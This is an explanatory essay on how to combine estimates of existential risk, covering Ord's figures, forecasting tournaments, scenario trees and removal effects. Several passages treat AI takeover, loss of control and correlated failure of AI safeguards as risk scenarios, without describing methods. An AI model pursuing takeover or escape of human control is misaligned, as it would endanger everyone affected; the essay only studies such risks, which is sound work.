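Using the wrong kind of figure can make the total too high or too low. In the earlier example, the stand-alone risks were 30% for AI and 10% each for pandemics and nuclear war, and the total was 43.3%. Adding the stand-alone risks would give 50%. Mistaking the realised risks of 27.2%, 8.0% and 8.0% for stand-alone ones and multiplying the chances of survival would give a total risk of 38.4%.

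Adding stand-alone risks is a harmless shortcut when they are small. The table assumes five independent sources with equal stand-alone risks.

| Stand-alone risk of each source | Sum of the five | Actual total | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4.9% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 50% | 41.0% | 9.0 points |
| 50% | 250% | 96.9% | 153.1 points |

Adding independent risks overstates the total risk by at most half the square of the sum. The sum is at most half a percentage point too high if the stand-alone risks add up to 10%, and at most two percentage points too high if they add up to 20%. An analyst can therefore tell from the sum alone whether it is worth multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each catastrophe instead.

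Several people have estimated the total risk directly, but for different outcomes and time periods. In the examples Aird (2020) collected, the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more, which is about 7% a century if the risk is steady. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100, and MacAskill put existential risk this century at about 1%. Aird also warns that many estimators had probably seen one another's figures, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

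### Ord's one in six

Ord published estimates of both the total risk and the separate risks, so a reader can check the total against its parts. The estimates below all come from *The Precipice* and cover the hundred years from 2020. Most are also in Aird's database.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
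| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
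| *Parts added* | about 1 in 5 | 19.0% |
| *Chances of survival multiplied* | about 1 in 6 | 17.8% |
| *Ord's own total* | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk gives a total risk 1.2 percentage points above Ord's, compared with 2.3 for adding the risks, and it rounds to his figure of one in six. This is slight evidence that Ord's estimates are stand-alone risks, since realised risks should add up to the total exactly.

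Rounding could explain the difference just as well. If Ord's unrounded estimate for AI was 8%, the separate risks would add up to 17%, which is also about one in six. The choice between adding and multiplying matters much less than the factor of three that Ord allows for error, which means his AI estimate alone could range from about 3% to 30%.

Four entries make up 98% of the sum. Two of them, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks, are catch-all categories that together account for more than a quarter of it, so adding only the named risks would give a much lower total.

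The table dates from 2020. In a 2024 talk, Ord said the risk from climate change had fallen, because the highest emissions scenarios now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon dioxide. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction. Ord gave no new figures, noting that the old ones were heavily rounded and that none of the risks had moved very far.

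His two clear changes would hardly affect the total. If the nuclear risk had tripled to 0.3%, multiplying would give a total of 18.0% instead of 17.8%, and removing climate change altogether would lower the total by less than 0.1 percentage points. Raising the AI estimate from 10% to 20% would increase the total to 27%.

### When one part is larger than the total

The gap between Ord's total and the sum of his separate risks is small enough to ignore. The gap was much larger in a 2022 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. The estimated risk of extinction from catastrophes this century was 1.77% based on forecasts about catastrophes of any kind, but 4.26% based on combining six separate categories of risk.

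Both calculations began with predictions from Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events. The forecasters had estimated the chance that a catastrophe would kill at least 10% or at least 95% of humanity. The author then estimated how likely the survivors were to die out, depending on how many were left and whether the catastrophe had wrecked infrastructure or changed the climate.

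The gap comes from the forecasts rather than the way they are combined, since adding the six categories gives 4.31%, almost the same as multiplying. The table compares the two calculations at each level of severity, and its middle column treats the six categories as independent.

| Outcome | Forecast for any cause | Six categories combined | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies | 32.0% | 33.3% | 9.6% |
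| At least 95% of humanity dies | 4.2% | 10.3% | 7.2% |
| Extinction | 1.77% | 4.26% | 2.84% |

The two approaches nearly agree on the milder outcome. But the forecasts imply a 7.2% chance that AI kills at least 95% of humanity and only a 4.2% chance that anything does. These estimates contradict each other, because the chance of a catastrophe from any cause must be at least as high as the chance of one from AI. Perhaps different people answered the two questions, or the same people answered without comparing their answers.

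The extinction forecasts contain the same contradiction, with AI alone at 2.84% and the total at 1.77%. The total must be at least 2.84% if the AI forecast is right, so anyone who accepts the 1.77% has to lower the AI forecast. Assuming that the risks are related doesn't help, because the total can't be smaller than any risk it includes.

### When the parts fall short of the total

A total can be larger than the sum of its parts without any contradiction if the list of parts is incomplete. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported an informal survey of people at a conference in Oxford. Participants gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100, and the median guesses for extinction were:

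| Cause | Median |
|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |
| *Overall risk of extinction* | 19% |

The eight parts add up to 17.6%, but some of them overlap. "All wars" includes nuclear wars, so the sum counts the 1% for nuclear war twice, and removing the duplicate leaves 16.6%. Armies might also use nanotechnology weapons. If every war that caused extinction involved nuclear or nanotechnology weapons, the estimates for those weapons would already cover "all wars", and the sum would be 13.6%.

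That leaves between 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points for everything else. Sandberg and Bostrom did not mean the list to include all the biggest risks, and they invited participants to suggest more. The suggestions included climate disasters, asteroid impacts, physics experiments and threats that nobody can yet specify. A few percentage points for all of these together seems plausible, so the participants' estimates may have been consistent.

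In this survey, adding the separate risks comes closer to the total than multiplying does, the opposite of the result for Ord's table. This doesn't justify adding, because the combined figure should be lower than the total when the list of risks is incomplete. Multiplying gives a figure about one percentage point lower than adding does.

Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They also mention *unpacking bias*, the tendency to judge an event more likely when a question spells out the ways it could happen. This bias would tend to make the separate risks add up to more than the total. It may have contributed to the high figures in the Forum analysis, but the survey's medians for separate risks add up to less than its median for the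 total.

### Why medians need not add up

The 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a better test, because its 169 forecasters spent months on the questions. They estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by a given date. Read literally, this is the realised risk from AI, so each forecaster's answers for the separate causes should add up to their total.

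The organisers asked about the total in a separate question and did not calculate it from the parts, as Hadshar notes in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100, where a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
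| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| *Sum of the above* | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| *Total, from the separate question* | 9.05% | 1% |

The separate risks add up to 88% of the total for catastrophe but less than half of the total for extinction. The sum for extinction is 0.47%, and multiplying the chances of avoiding each risk gives the same figure because the risks are so small. The gap is proportionally wider for extinction by 2050, for which AI, nuclear war and natural causes other than pathogens add up to 0.04% and the total is 0.3%.

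Unlisted causes could fill some of the gap, but they would have to contribute 0.53 percentage points by 2100, more than AI does. A more likely explanation is that the median risks need not add up to the median total, even when each forecaster's own numbers add up. For example, one forecaster might give AI 3%, another pandemics 3%, and a third nuclear war 3%, with each putting the other two dangers at zero. Every forecaster's total is 3%, so the median total is 3%, but the median for each danger is zero.

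Adding medians can also overstate the total. If each forecaster instead gave 3% to two of the dangers and zero to the third, and the zero went to a different danger each time, the three medians would add up to 9%, but the median total would be 6%. Means don't have this problem, and in both cases the mean forecasts for the three dangers add up exactly to the mean total.

The tournament's individual forecasts fit this explanation. Another analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum converted them to annual risks and left out answers of exactly zero. For superforecasters and experts combined, the medians for AI, nuclear war and natural causes other than pathogens added up to half of the median total. The means added up to 90% of the mean total, leaving 10% for pathogens and any unlisted causes.

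A few very worried people can dominate a mean. The highest forecast of total extinction risk in that dataset was 4% a year, equivalent to 96% by 2100. An organiser who prefers medians could divide the median total among the causes according to the average share that forecasters gave each one. The parts would then add up to the total, and no single forecaster could change that total very much.

Some forecasters may also have been inconsistent. Williams, who summarised the tournament's results on biological risks, reports that seven biorisk experts put the chance of extinction from pathogens at about 1%, more than eighty times the superforecasters' figure. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for specific causes of disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific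 ones, or that the experts were thinking of a cause the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

The biological figures have another weakness when added to a total. Some of the tournament's funders worried that discussing how a pathogen could kill everyone might spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers kept those questions out of the main tournament and asked them in separate surveys. Forecasters therefore had months to debate AI and nuclear war with one another, but no such chance to debate biological risks.

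Researchers can also accidentally compare the risk from one cause with the total risk. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100, without naming a cause. The superforecasters' median was 1%. Hadshar compares this with the 0.225% that the same group had given for extinction *from AI* without that assumption, and concludes that assuming AGI more than quadrupled the risk. But the median superforecaster had already put extinction from all causes at 1%. The comparison is fair if respondents took the later question to be about AI alone, but if they took it literally, assuming AGI may have changed their answers very little.

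The choice of forecasters matters more than any of this. The median expert's total was 6%, six times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either group's mind. Results so far don't settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but none of those questions could test a forecast of extinction by 2100.

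### Dividing one total among exclusive scenarios

Starting with a total and dividing it up ensures that the parts don't contradict it. The essay on AGI written for Open Philanthropy's competition takes this approach. It starts with a 26% chance of an AGI-related catastrophe, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, and derives that figure from Metaculus forecasts and a model of when AGI might arrive.

The essay then divides those catastrophes using four questions: how intensely developers compete, how quickly AI improves, whether one system or several become dominant, and whether the AI is aligned. Each question has two answers, which makes sixteen branches. For instance, the essay assigns 60% to intense competition, then 50% to rapid improvement, 60% to a single dominant system and 70% to misalignment. Multiplying these gives 12.6%, the share of AGI-related catastrophes that fall in that branch.

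For each branch, they estimated how often people losing control of AI would be the cause and how often humanity could recover. The following table shows the totals across all branches. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Cause of catastrophe | Humanity cannot recover | Humanity can recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Anything else related to AGI | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
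| *Both* | 11.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% |
| *No AGI-related catastrophe* | | | 74.0% |

The estimates for existential catastrophe, roughly 6% from loss of control and 6% from everything else, are realised risks within this set of scenarios, so they can be added. One reason for choosing this method was that each estimate constrains the others. Anyone who thinks the risk from loss of control should be 10% has to take the extra percentage points from another cell and explain why.

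Requiring the table to sum to 100% constrains how probability is divided among the outcomes, but it doesn't make the individual figures accurate. If the true chance of an AGI-related catastrophe is 13% rather than 26%, every figure for such catastrophes in the table is twice as high as it should be, but the total is still 100%. The writers expected the forecasts behind the 26% to be very uncertain.

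The table also leaves out dangers unrelated to AGI. The essay puts the chance of AGI by 2070 at 65% or more. Multiplying the 11.7% risk of an AGI-related existential catastrophe by 65% lowers it to 7.6%. To reach a total for all causes, an analyst would have to estimate the share of the other 92.4% of futures in which a pandemic, a nuclear war or something else destroys humanity.

### How a long list produces a bleak total

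Combining separate estimates can also produce a total that the estimator doesn't believe. Someone who cautiously gives each of twenty threats a stand-alone risk of 5% has implied a total risk of 64%. None of the guesses looks alarming, and the person may never have believed that humanity was more likely than not to perish.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, work through an extreme version. They imagine many civilisations facing a number of independent threats, and suppose that nobody knows what fraction of civilisations survives each one. They therefore treat every fraction from none to all as equally likely, an assumption known as a *uniform prior*. The average of those fractions is one half, so the chance of surviving *N* threats is 1/2 multiplied by itself *N* times:

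| Number of threats | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

Gerig and colleagues then lower these chances further with a separate argument, based on the fact that we live early in our civilisation's possible history. But if the list of threats is long, most of the reduction comes from the list. A uniform prior gives an asteroid impact the same even odds of destroying a civilisation as a nuclear war, although it may seem to express only ignorance. Each threat added to the list halves the chance of survival, even if the analyst knows only its name.

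The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the list. If each threat is given a 50% risk, listing pandemics as a single threat leaves a 50% chance of survival. Splitting them into influenza, coronaviruses and engineered pathogens leaves 12.5%, though the world is no more dangerous. Smaller guesses have the same effect, less dramatically. Five kinds of pandemic at 5% each give a total risk of 22.6%, more than four times the 5% the analyst might have given to pandemics as a whole.

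An analyst can avoid this by estimating the risk of the whole category first and then dividing it. If pandemics have a stand-alone risk of 10% and there are five equally dangerous, independent kinds, each should get about 2.1%, and less if the list is longer.

Humanity's estimated chance of survival is higher when the number of threats is uncertain than when it is fixed at the average. With exactly three threats and an even chance of surviving each, humanity survives all of them 12.5% of the time. Gerig and colleagues also consider a distribution in which the number of threats varies. If its average is three, there is a 25% chance of no threats, and the chance of survival rises to 40%. Most of the futures in which humanity survives are ones with few threats.

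A short list can understate the total by leaving risks out. Gerig and colleagues point out that before the 1930s no one could have imagined the threat of nuclear war. Ord included a separate estimate for unforeseen risks, as large as his estimate for engineered pandemics. A single estimate for all unlisted risks is safer than a dozen speculative ones, because it requires the analyst to judge the combined risk.

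### Checks for coherence

An analyst can catch most of these problems with a few checks before publishing a total:

- *Match the definitions.* The total and all its parts should use the same outcome, horizon and level of effort. The 6% for extinction from all causes by 2100 and Ord's one in ten for existential catastrophe from AI within a century cannot belong to the same sum.
- *Compare narrower events with broader ones.* Extinction can be no more likely than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and an event by 2030 can be no more likely than the same event by 2050. According to one participant in the 2022 tournament, some forecasters got the second of these wrong.
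- *Check the limits.* The total can be no lower than the largest stand-alone risk. If the list covers every cause, the total can also be no higher than the sum of the stand-alone risks. Both limits hold however the risks are related.
- *Look at the remainder.* Subtracting the realised risks from the total leaves the risk from everything unlisted. A negative remainder is a contradiction. A large one may be reasonable, but the respondent should be able to say what it consists of.
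- *Split a category and put it back together.* If someone gives pandemics 3%, but gives natural and engineered pandemics realised risks that add up to 5%, at least one of the answers needs to change.
- *Check each person before taking medians.* A group of consistent forecasters can produce medians that do not add up, and a group of inconsistent ones can produce medians that do.

When a check fails, the respondent should revise the figures, because only the respondent knows which ones they thought about most. Scaling the parts to fit the total is quicker, but it assumes that the total is right. In the Forum analysis, this would cut the estimated extinction risk from AI from 2.84% to about 1.2%. Scaling the total to fit the parts would raise the total from 1.77% to more than 4%.

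## Combining risks that affect one another

Existential risks are probably not independent, so multiplying the chances of survival can give the wrong total. The total is still at least the largest stand-alone risk and at most the sum of all of them. For example, if A and B have stand-alone risks of 10% and 12%, their total is between 12% and 22%. The exact figure is the sum minus the *overlap*, the share of futures in which each danger would have destroyed humanity without the other. If the risks are independent, the overlap is 1.2% and the total is 20.8%.

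Assuming independence therefore gives a total near the upper limit. If that assumption is wrong, it could overstate the total by up to 8.8 percentage points but understate it by at most 1.2. The range of possible totals widens as the list grows. For the earlier list of twenty threats at 5% each, independence gives 64%, but the total could be anything from 5% to 100%.

If Ord's estimates are stand-alone risks, their total must lie between 10% and 19%. In *The Precipice*, Ord expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", which would put the total below the 17.8% it would be if the risks were independent. That correlation could explain his figure of one in six just as well as rounding does. He recommends starting from independence and then checking how the answer changes if the risks are fully correlated or fully anti-correlated.

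### Shared causes and dangers that exclude each other

A and B have these same stand-alone risks in the earlier example, where a great-power war makes both more likely. Of 1,000 futures, 200 include the war, and A or B destroys humanity in 116 of those. A or B destroys humanity in 78 of the 800 futures without the war. The combined risk is 19.4%, 1.4 percentage points lower than if the two risks were independent.

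The total is lower because the war concentrates both dangers in the same futures, leaving more futures with neither. In 26 futures out of 1,000, each danger would be enough on its own to destroy humanity, compared with 12 if the risks were independent.

The war is still harmful, because without it each risk would be 5% and the total would be 9.75%. It lowers the total only if the separate risks are held at 10% and 12%, and they are that high because of the war.

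If dangers exclude each other, their total probability is the sum of their separate probabilities, 22% in this case. For instance, an AI takeover requires rapid technological progress, while a permanent decline from exhausted resources is more likely if progress stalls. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, discusses another such pair, hostile AI and the "great filter", a supposed obstacle that stops civilisations from spreading through space. An AI that destroyed its makers could presumably spread through space, so hostile AI would not explain why space looks empty. Miller models what people should conclude if they have evidence for both dangers but know that at most one is real.

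### Safeguards and outcomes that share causes

A shared cause has the opposite effect on safeguards, because a disaster happens only if all of them fail. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that if they always fail together, the chance of disaster is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

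Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against a similar mistake when combining the chances of different outcomes. They distinguish three ways in which AI could end humanity's prospects: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Once something has gone badly wrong, there is some chance of avoiding each outcome, but multiplying those three chances does not generally give the chance of avoiding all three, because the outcomes can overlap and have causes in common.

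They give no numerical estimates, but a hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. If humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three outcomes, multiplying gives a 72.9% chance of avoiding all three. The correct figure is 90% if the three outcomes would all occur in the same futures, and 70% if no two would ever occur in the same future.

The three chances must also start from the same event. An analyst cannot combine the chance of avoiding extinction after a global disaster with the chance of keeping human influence during decades of gradual automation. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total differently:

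> Total AI risk = (chance of a global AI catastrophe × chance that it leads to at least one of the three outcomes) + chance of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe

This holds however the outcomes are related. The last term is easy to forget. It includes outcomes that involve no single disaster, such as people handing over one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take back control.

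They also caution against judging a safety measure only by its effect on the chance of recovery. Suppose that a global AI catastrophe occurs in 100 of 1,000 possible futures, and that humanity never recovers in 20 of those 100. A warning system prevents 60 of the recoverable catastrophes and five of the permanent ones. Humanity recovers from 20 of the remaining 35, so its chance of recovery after a catastrophe has fallen from 80% to 57%, even though existential risk has also fallen, from 2% to 1.5%.

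### When one catastrophe prepares the way for another

One danger can also lead to another. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) examines a case involving climate engineering. Governments could cool the Earth fairly cheaply by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If the spraying stopped, temperatures could rise by around 2°C per decade, ten times as fast as when the paper appeared.

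Governments would have a strong reason to keep spraying, but a pandemic or nuclear war might leave nobody able to do it. The survivors would then face very rapid warming while their society was in ruins. Baum and colleagues think the worst cases could plausibly include human extinction, although they stress that the effects are very uncertain.

Specialists who work separately can miss this risk. A biologist who counts only pandemics that could kill everyone unaided will leave it out, and so will a climate scientist who assumes that the spraying continues. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a pandemic that wrecks society without killing everyone, a 20% chance that spraying is under way at the time, and a 30% chance that the two disasters together would kill everyone. The risk of extinction is then 0.6%, six times Ord's estimate for climate change.

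The total risk can then exceed the sum of the specialists' estimates, which is otherwise its upper limit. Counting the double catastrophe under one of its causes, most naturally the pandemic that starts it, fixes this, but the biologist estimating pandemic risk then needs a forecast of climate policy. Similarly, Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* argues that whether climate engineering is a good idea depends partly on how likely another catastrophe is to interrupt it.

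One catastrophe could also lessen the effects of another. Baum and colleagues mention that the smoke from a nuclear war could cool an overheated planet. Precautions against one risk can also affect others. Nuclear power reduces greenhouse gas emissions but may help nuclear weapons spread, while food stocks and isolated refuges protect against several disasters.

A *risk factor* is an event or condition that raises other existential risks, whether or not it could destroy humanity directly. Great-power war is the usual example. Ord guessed that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight one another. He put the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points, far more than his estimates for nuclear war and climate change combined.

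Adding those 1.7 points to Ord's table as an extra row would count them twice, because they are already part of his estimates for AI, pandemics and the other dangers. Ord has explained that his separate 0.1% for nuclear war covers both direct extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. He assumed that a collapse was roughly ten times as likely as direct extinction but that humanity would recover from nine in ten, so the two contribute about equally. He did not include the way a nuclear standoff might raise other risks even if nobody fired a missile.

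### How AI could raise other risks

AI could be a risk factor too. *Great power conflict*, from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, suggests that rapid progress in AI could make a great-power war more likely. AI could also make weapons easier to build and use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that allow for more attackers, more attacks by each one, a better chance of success at each step, and more damage from each success.

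These effects multiply. If AI doubled the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes and the chance that an attack succeeds, there would be eight times as many successful attacks. The same arithmetic applies to engineered pathogens, but the size of each effect could be very different. Jackson and colleagues report that the effect that matters most varies even between kinds of cyberattack.

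Ignoring this link can cause a larger error when estimating each risk than when combining them. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and pandemic risk includes AI-designed pathogens. If progress is fast, the risk is 20% from AI and 10% from pandemics. If progress is slow, each risk is 2%. The risks are otherwise independent.

The stand-alone risks are then 11% for AI and 6% for pandemics, and the correct total is 16.0%. Someone who combines the two as if they were independent gets 16.3%, which is only 0.3 percentage points too high. But if the biologist ignores fast AI progress and reports a pandemic risk of 2%, the combined figure is 12.8%, which is 3.2 points too low.

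### How safe AI could lower other risks

Delaying very capable AI would give people more time to make it safe, but if that AI could prevent most other catastrophes, the delay would also leave people exposed to those catastrophes for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* models this trade-off for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field.

The model distinguishes two kinds of danger. A *state risk* builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, as the risk from asteroids does. A *step risk* comes with a particular event, such as the arrival of a new technology, and does not keep growing afterwards. The main assumptions are:

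- Superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.
- Each year of safety research lowers that risk by about one percentage point.
- State risks from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage add up to about 0.003% a year.
- Step risks from other new technologies, mainly engineered pathogens and dangers that nobody has foreseen, add up to about 8% over the century.
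- Safe superintelligence would end all other existential risks.

The figures for other dangers come from Ord. If only state risks are counted, the argument for delay is overwhelming, because waiting a year lowers the risk from AI about 300 times as much as it raises the other risks. Step risks make the choice less clear. The next table shows what the assumptions imply if step risks total 8.4%, spread evenly across the century. That total comes from multiplying the chances of surviving each risk, based on Ord's estimates.

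| Superintelligence arrives in | Risk that something else comes first | Risk from AI on arrival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2042 | 1.8% | 30% | 31.3% |
| 2062 | 3.6% | 10% | 13.2% |
| 2072 | 4.4% | about 0% | 4.4% |
| 2092 | 6.2% | about 0% | 6.2% |

With these numbers, total risk falls with every year of delay until 2072 and then rises slowly.

The essay concludes that delay stops being worthwhile once it adds more than about one percentage point a year to the other risks. That threshold is too low when the risk from AI is large. If AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity on arrival, half of the futures that another catastrophe ruins during the delay would have been lost to AI anyway. So delay would have to add about two percentage points a year to the other risks to cancel its benefit.

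The steady improvement of one point a year is a weaker part of the model, and the essay calls it very uncertain. The essay also gives reasons why waiting could make AI more dangerous. Computer hardware would get cheaper, so more groups could afford to build superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. A war or a worsening climate could make governments more reckless. If these effects cancelled out the gains from safety research, delay would only add to the other risks.

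The order in which technologies arrive also matters. If safe superintelligence came first, it might protect humanity from engineered pathogens, but rushing to build it would leave less time for safety research. The essay therefore favours slowing down the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, though it notes that countries might struggle to coordinate this.

### Two worlds without an AI catastrophe

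A pandemic estimate that assumes no AI catastrophe depends on what AI does instead. If Ord's one-in-thirty estimate for engineered pandemics is spread evenly over the century, the risk is 3.3% in a world where nobody builds superintelligence, but 0.7% in one where safe superintelligence ends the danger after twenty years. If AI also doubled the danger during those twenty years by making pathogens easier to design, the risk would be 1.3%.

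Averaging these figures would hide why they differ. A scenario tree is more informative because it gives the pandemic risk in each world along with the chance of that world.

### A small scenario tree

A *scenario tree* starts with one question about the future and asks further questions that depend on the answers. Suppose people have an 80% chance of developing advanced AI this century. If they do, it has a 15% chance of taking over and destroying humanity. If it is safe, the risk from pandemics is 2.5%, and if nobody develops it, that risk is 10%. To keep the tree small, suppose all the pandemic risk comes after AI would have arrived.

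| What happens with AI | Futures out of 1,000 | AI destroys humanity | A pandemic destroys humanity | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops advanced AI | 200 | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Advanced AI takes over | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Advanced AI is safe | 680 | 0 | 17 | 663 |
| *All futures* | 1,000 | 120 | 37 | 843 |

The total risk is 15.7%, of which AI accounts for 12 percentage points and pandemics for 3.7.

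Separate specialists could easily get a different total from the same beliefs. The AI specialist would report a stand-alone risk of 12%. A biologist who imagined a world without advanced AI would report a pandemic risk of 10%, and combining the two as independent risks would give 20.8%. If the biologist instead imagined that AI was safe in the 120 takeover futures, the pandemic risk would be 4.0% and the combined total 15.5%. The tree gives the right total without anyone having to decide what would have happened in those 120 futures.

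It requires four probability judgements instead of two. A branch that ends in an existential catastrophe needs no further questions, but a question about something humanity would survive, such as a war, can double the number of branches. Ten such yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 branches.

An analyst therefore has to choose the questions carefully. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of AI causing extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecasts. An event scored low if it would change a forecast greatly but was almost certain not to happen.

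Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. That is encouraging, although eight forecasters is a small group. The method also took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

### Networks and simulations

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows connect each event to those it directly affects. The analyst gives each event a probability for every combination of the events that point to it occurring or not. In the war example, arrows run from the war to A and to B. The analyst must estimate five probabilities: the chance of war, and the chances of A and of B with and without war.

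A network needs fewer probabilities than a full tree when most events don't directly affect one another. Suppose there are ten survivable events and two existential dangers, and each of the twelve depends on at most two others. A network then needs at most 48 probabilities, whereas a full tree could need more than 3,000. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) favours Bayesian methods for AI partly because analysts can update their estimates as they test new systems.

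Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts on such models, list several drawbacks. An event that depends on many others needs a very large table of probabilities, since each additional yes-or-no influence doubles the size of the table. Experts find those probabilities hard to estimate when there are few past cases. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it could not represent a situation in which rapid AI progress makes war more likely and the threat of war makes governments speed up AI.

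A *simulation over time* avoids this problem by letting events in one period affect those in the next. For example, a war in 2035 could delay advanced AI, while the same war in 2060 might lead governments to deploy it recklessly. For each simulated year, the computer randomly determines whether a war starts, advanced AI arrives or a catastrophe occurs, using probabilities that depend on what has already happened. It simulates the century many times and counts how often each danger destroys humanity.

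Simulating rare events takes many repetitions, because a danger with a 0.1% risk would destroy humanity in only about one simulated century out of a thousand. A million repetitions would reduce the random error to about 3% of the estimate, but they would not correct a bad guess about how war affects AI.

This table shows how many probabilities each method needs, first for the war example and then with ten survivable events instead of one. The last two rows assume that each event depends on at most two others, and the simulation uses five periods.

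| Method | War example | Ten survivable events |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower limits | 2 | 2 |
| Separate risks and their overlap | 3 | 3 |
| Scenario tree | 5 | up to 3,071 |
| Bayesian network | 5 | up to 48 |
| Simulation | 25 | up to 240 |

The overlap is easy to include if someone can estimate it. Equivalently, one can estimate the second risk only in futures that would escape the first. In the war example, A has a 10% risk, and B would occur in 10.4% of futures without A. Multiplying the chances of survival, 90% and 89.6%, gives an 80.6% chance of escaping both, so the total risk is correctly 19.4%, without assuming independence. This approach is difficult because a specialist on B has to notice that futures without A are more likely to be peaceful.

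Modeling the links between risks in more detail is worth the effort only if it could change the answer someone needs. If any total between 12% and 22% would lead to the same decision, the two separate risk estimates are enough. Otherwise, the analyst should model the strongest links first, because a weak link requires as many guesses as a strong one and barely changes the total.

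## Comparing risks when deciding which to reduce

People often estimate existential risks to decide which one to work on. For that, they need to know how much eliminating one danger would reduce total risk if the others stayed the same. This reduction is the danger's *removal effect*.

### How far the total falls when one risk goes

Eliminating a danger saves humanity only in futures where that danger would have struck and nothing else would have. If the risks are independent,

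> Removal effect = stand-alone risk × chance of surviving all the other risks

In the example of two 90% risks, where the biological danger comes before the AI danger, eliminating either one lowers total risk from 99% to 90%, a reduction of 90% × 10%, or 9 percentage points. Someone comparing the realised risks of 90% and 9% would wrongly conclude that eliminating the biological danger does ten times as much good. The biological danger destroys humanity in 900 of 1,000 futures, but AI would later have destroyed it in 810 of those, so eliminating the biological danger saves only 90. Eliminating the AI danger also saves 90, the futures in which humanity survives the biological danger but is then destroyed by AI.

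A short derivation shows why stand-alone risks always put independent dangers in the right order. Let *S* be the chance of surviving every danger, and let *q* be the stand-alone risk from one of them. Eliminating that danger raises the chance of survival from *S* to *S* / (1 − *q*), so

> Removal effect = *S* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

Because *S* is the same for every danger and *q* / (1 − *q*) rises with *q*, removing the danger with the largest stand-alone risk has the largest effect, whatever order the dangers come in.

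| Example | Danger | Stand-alone risk | Realised risk | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 90% risks | Biology (first) | 90% | 90% | 9 points |
| | AI (second) | 90% | 9% | 9 points |
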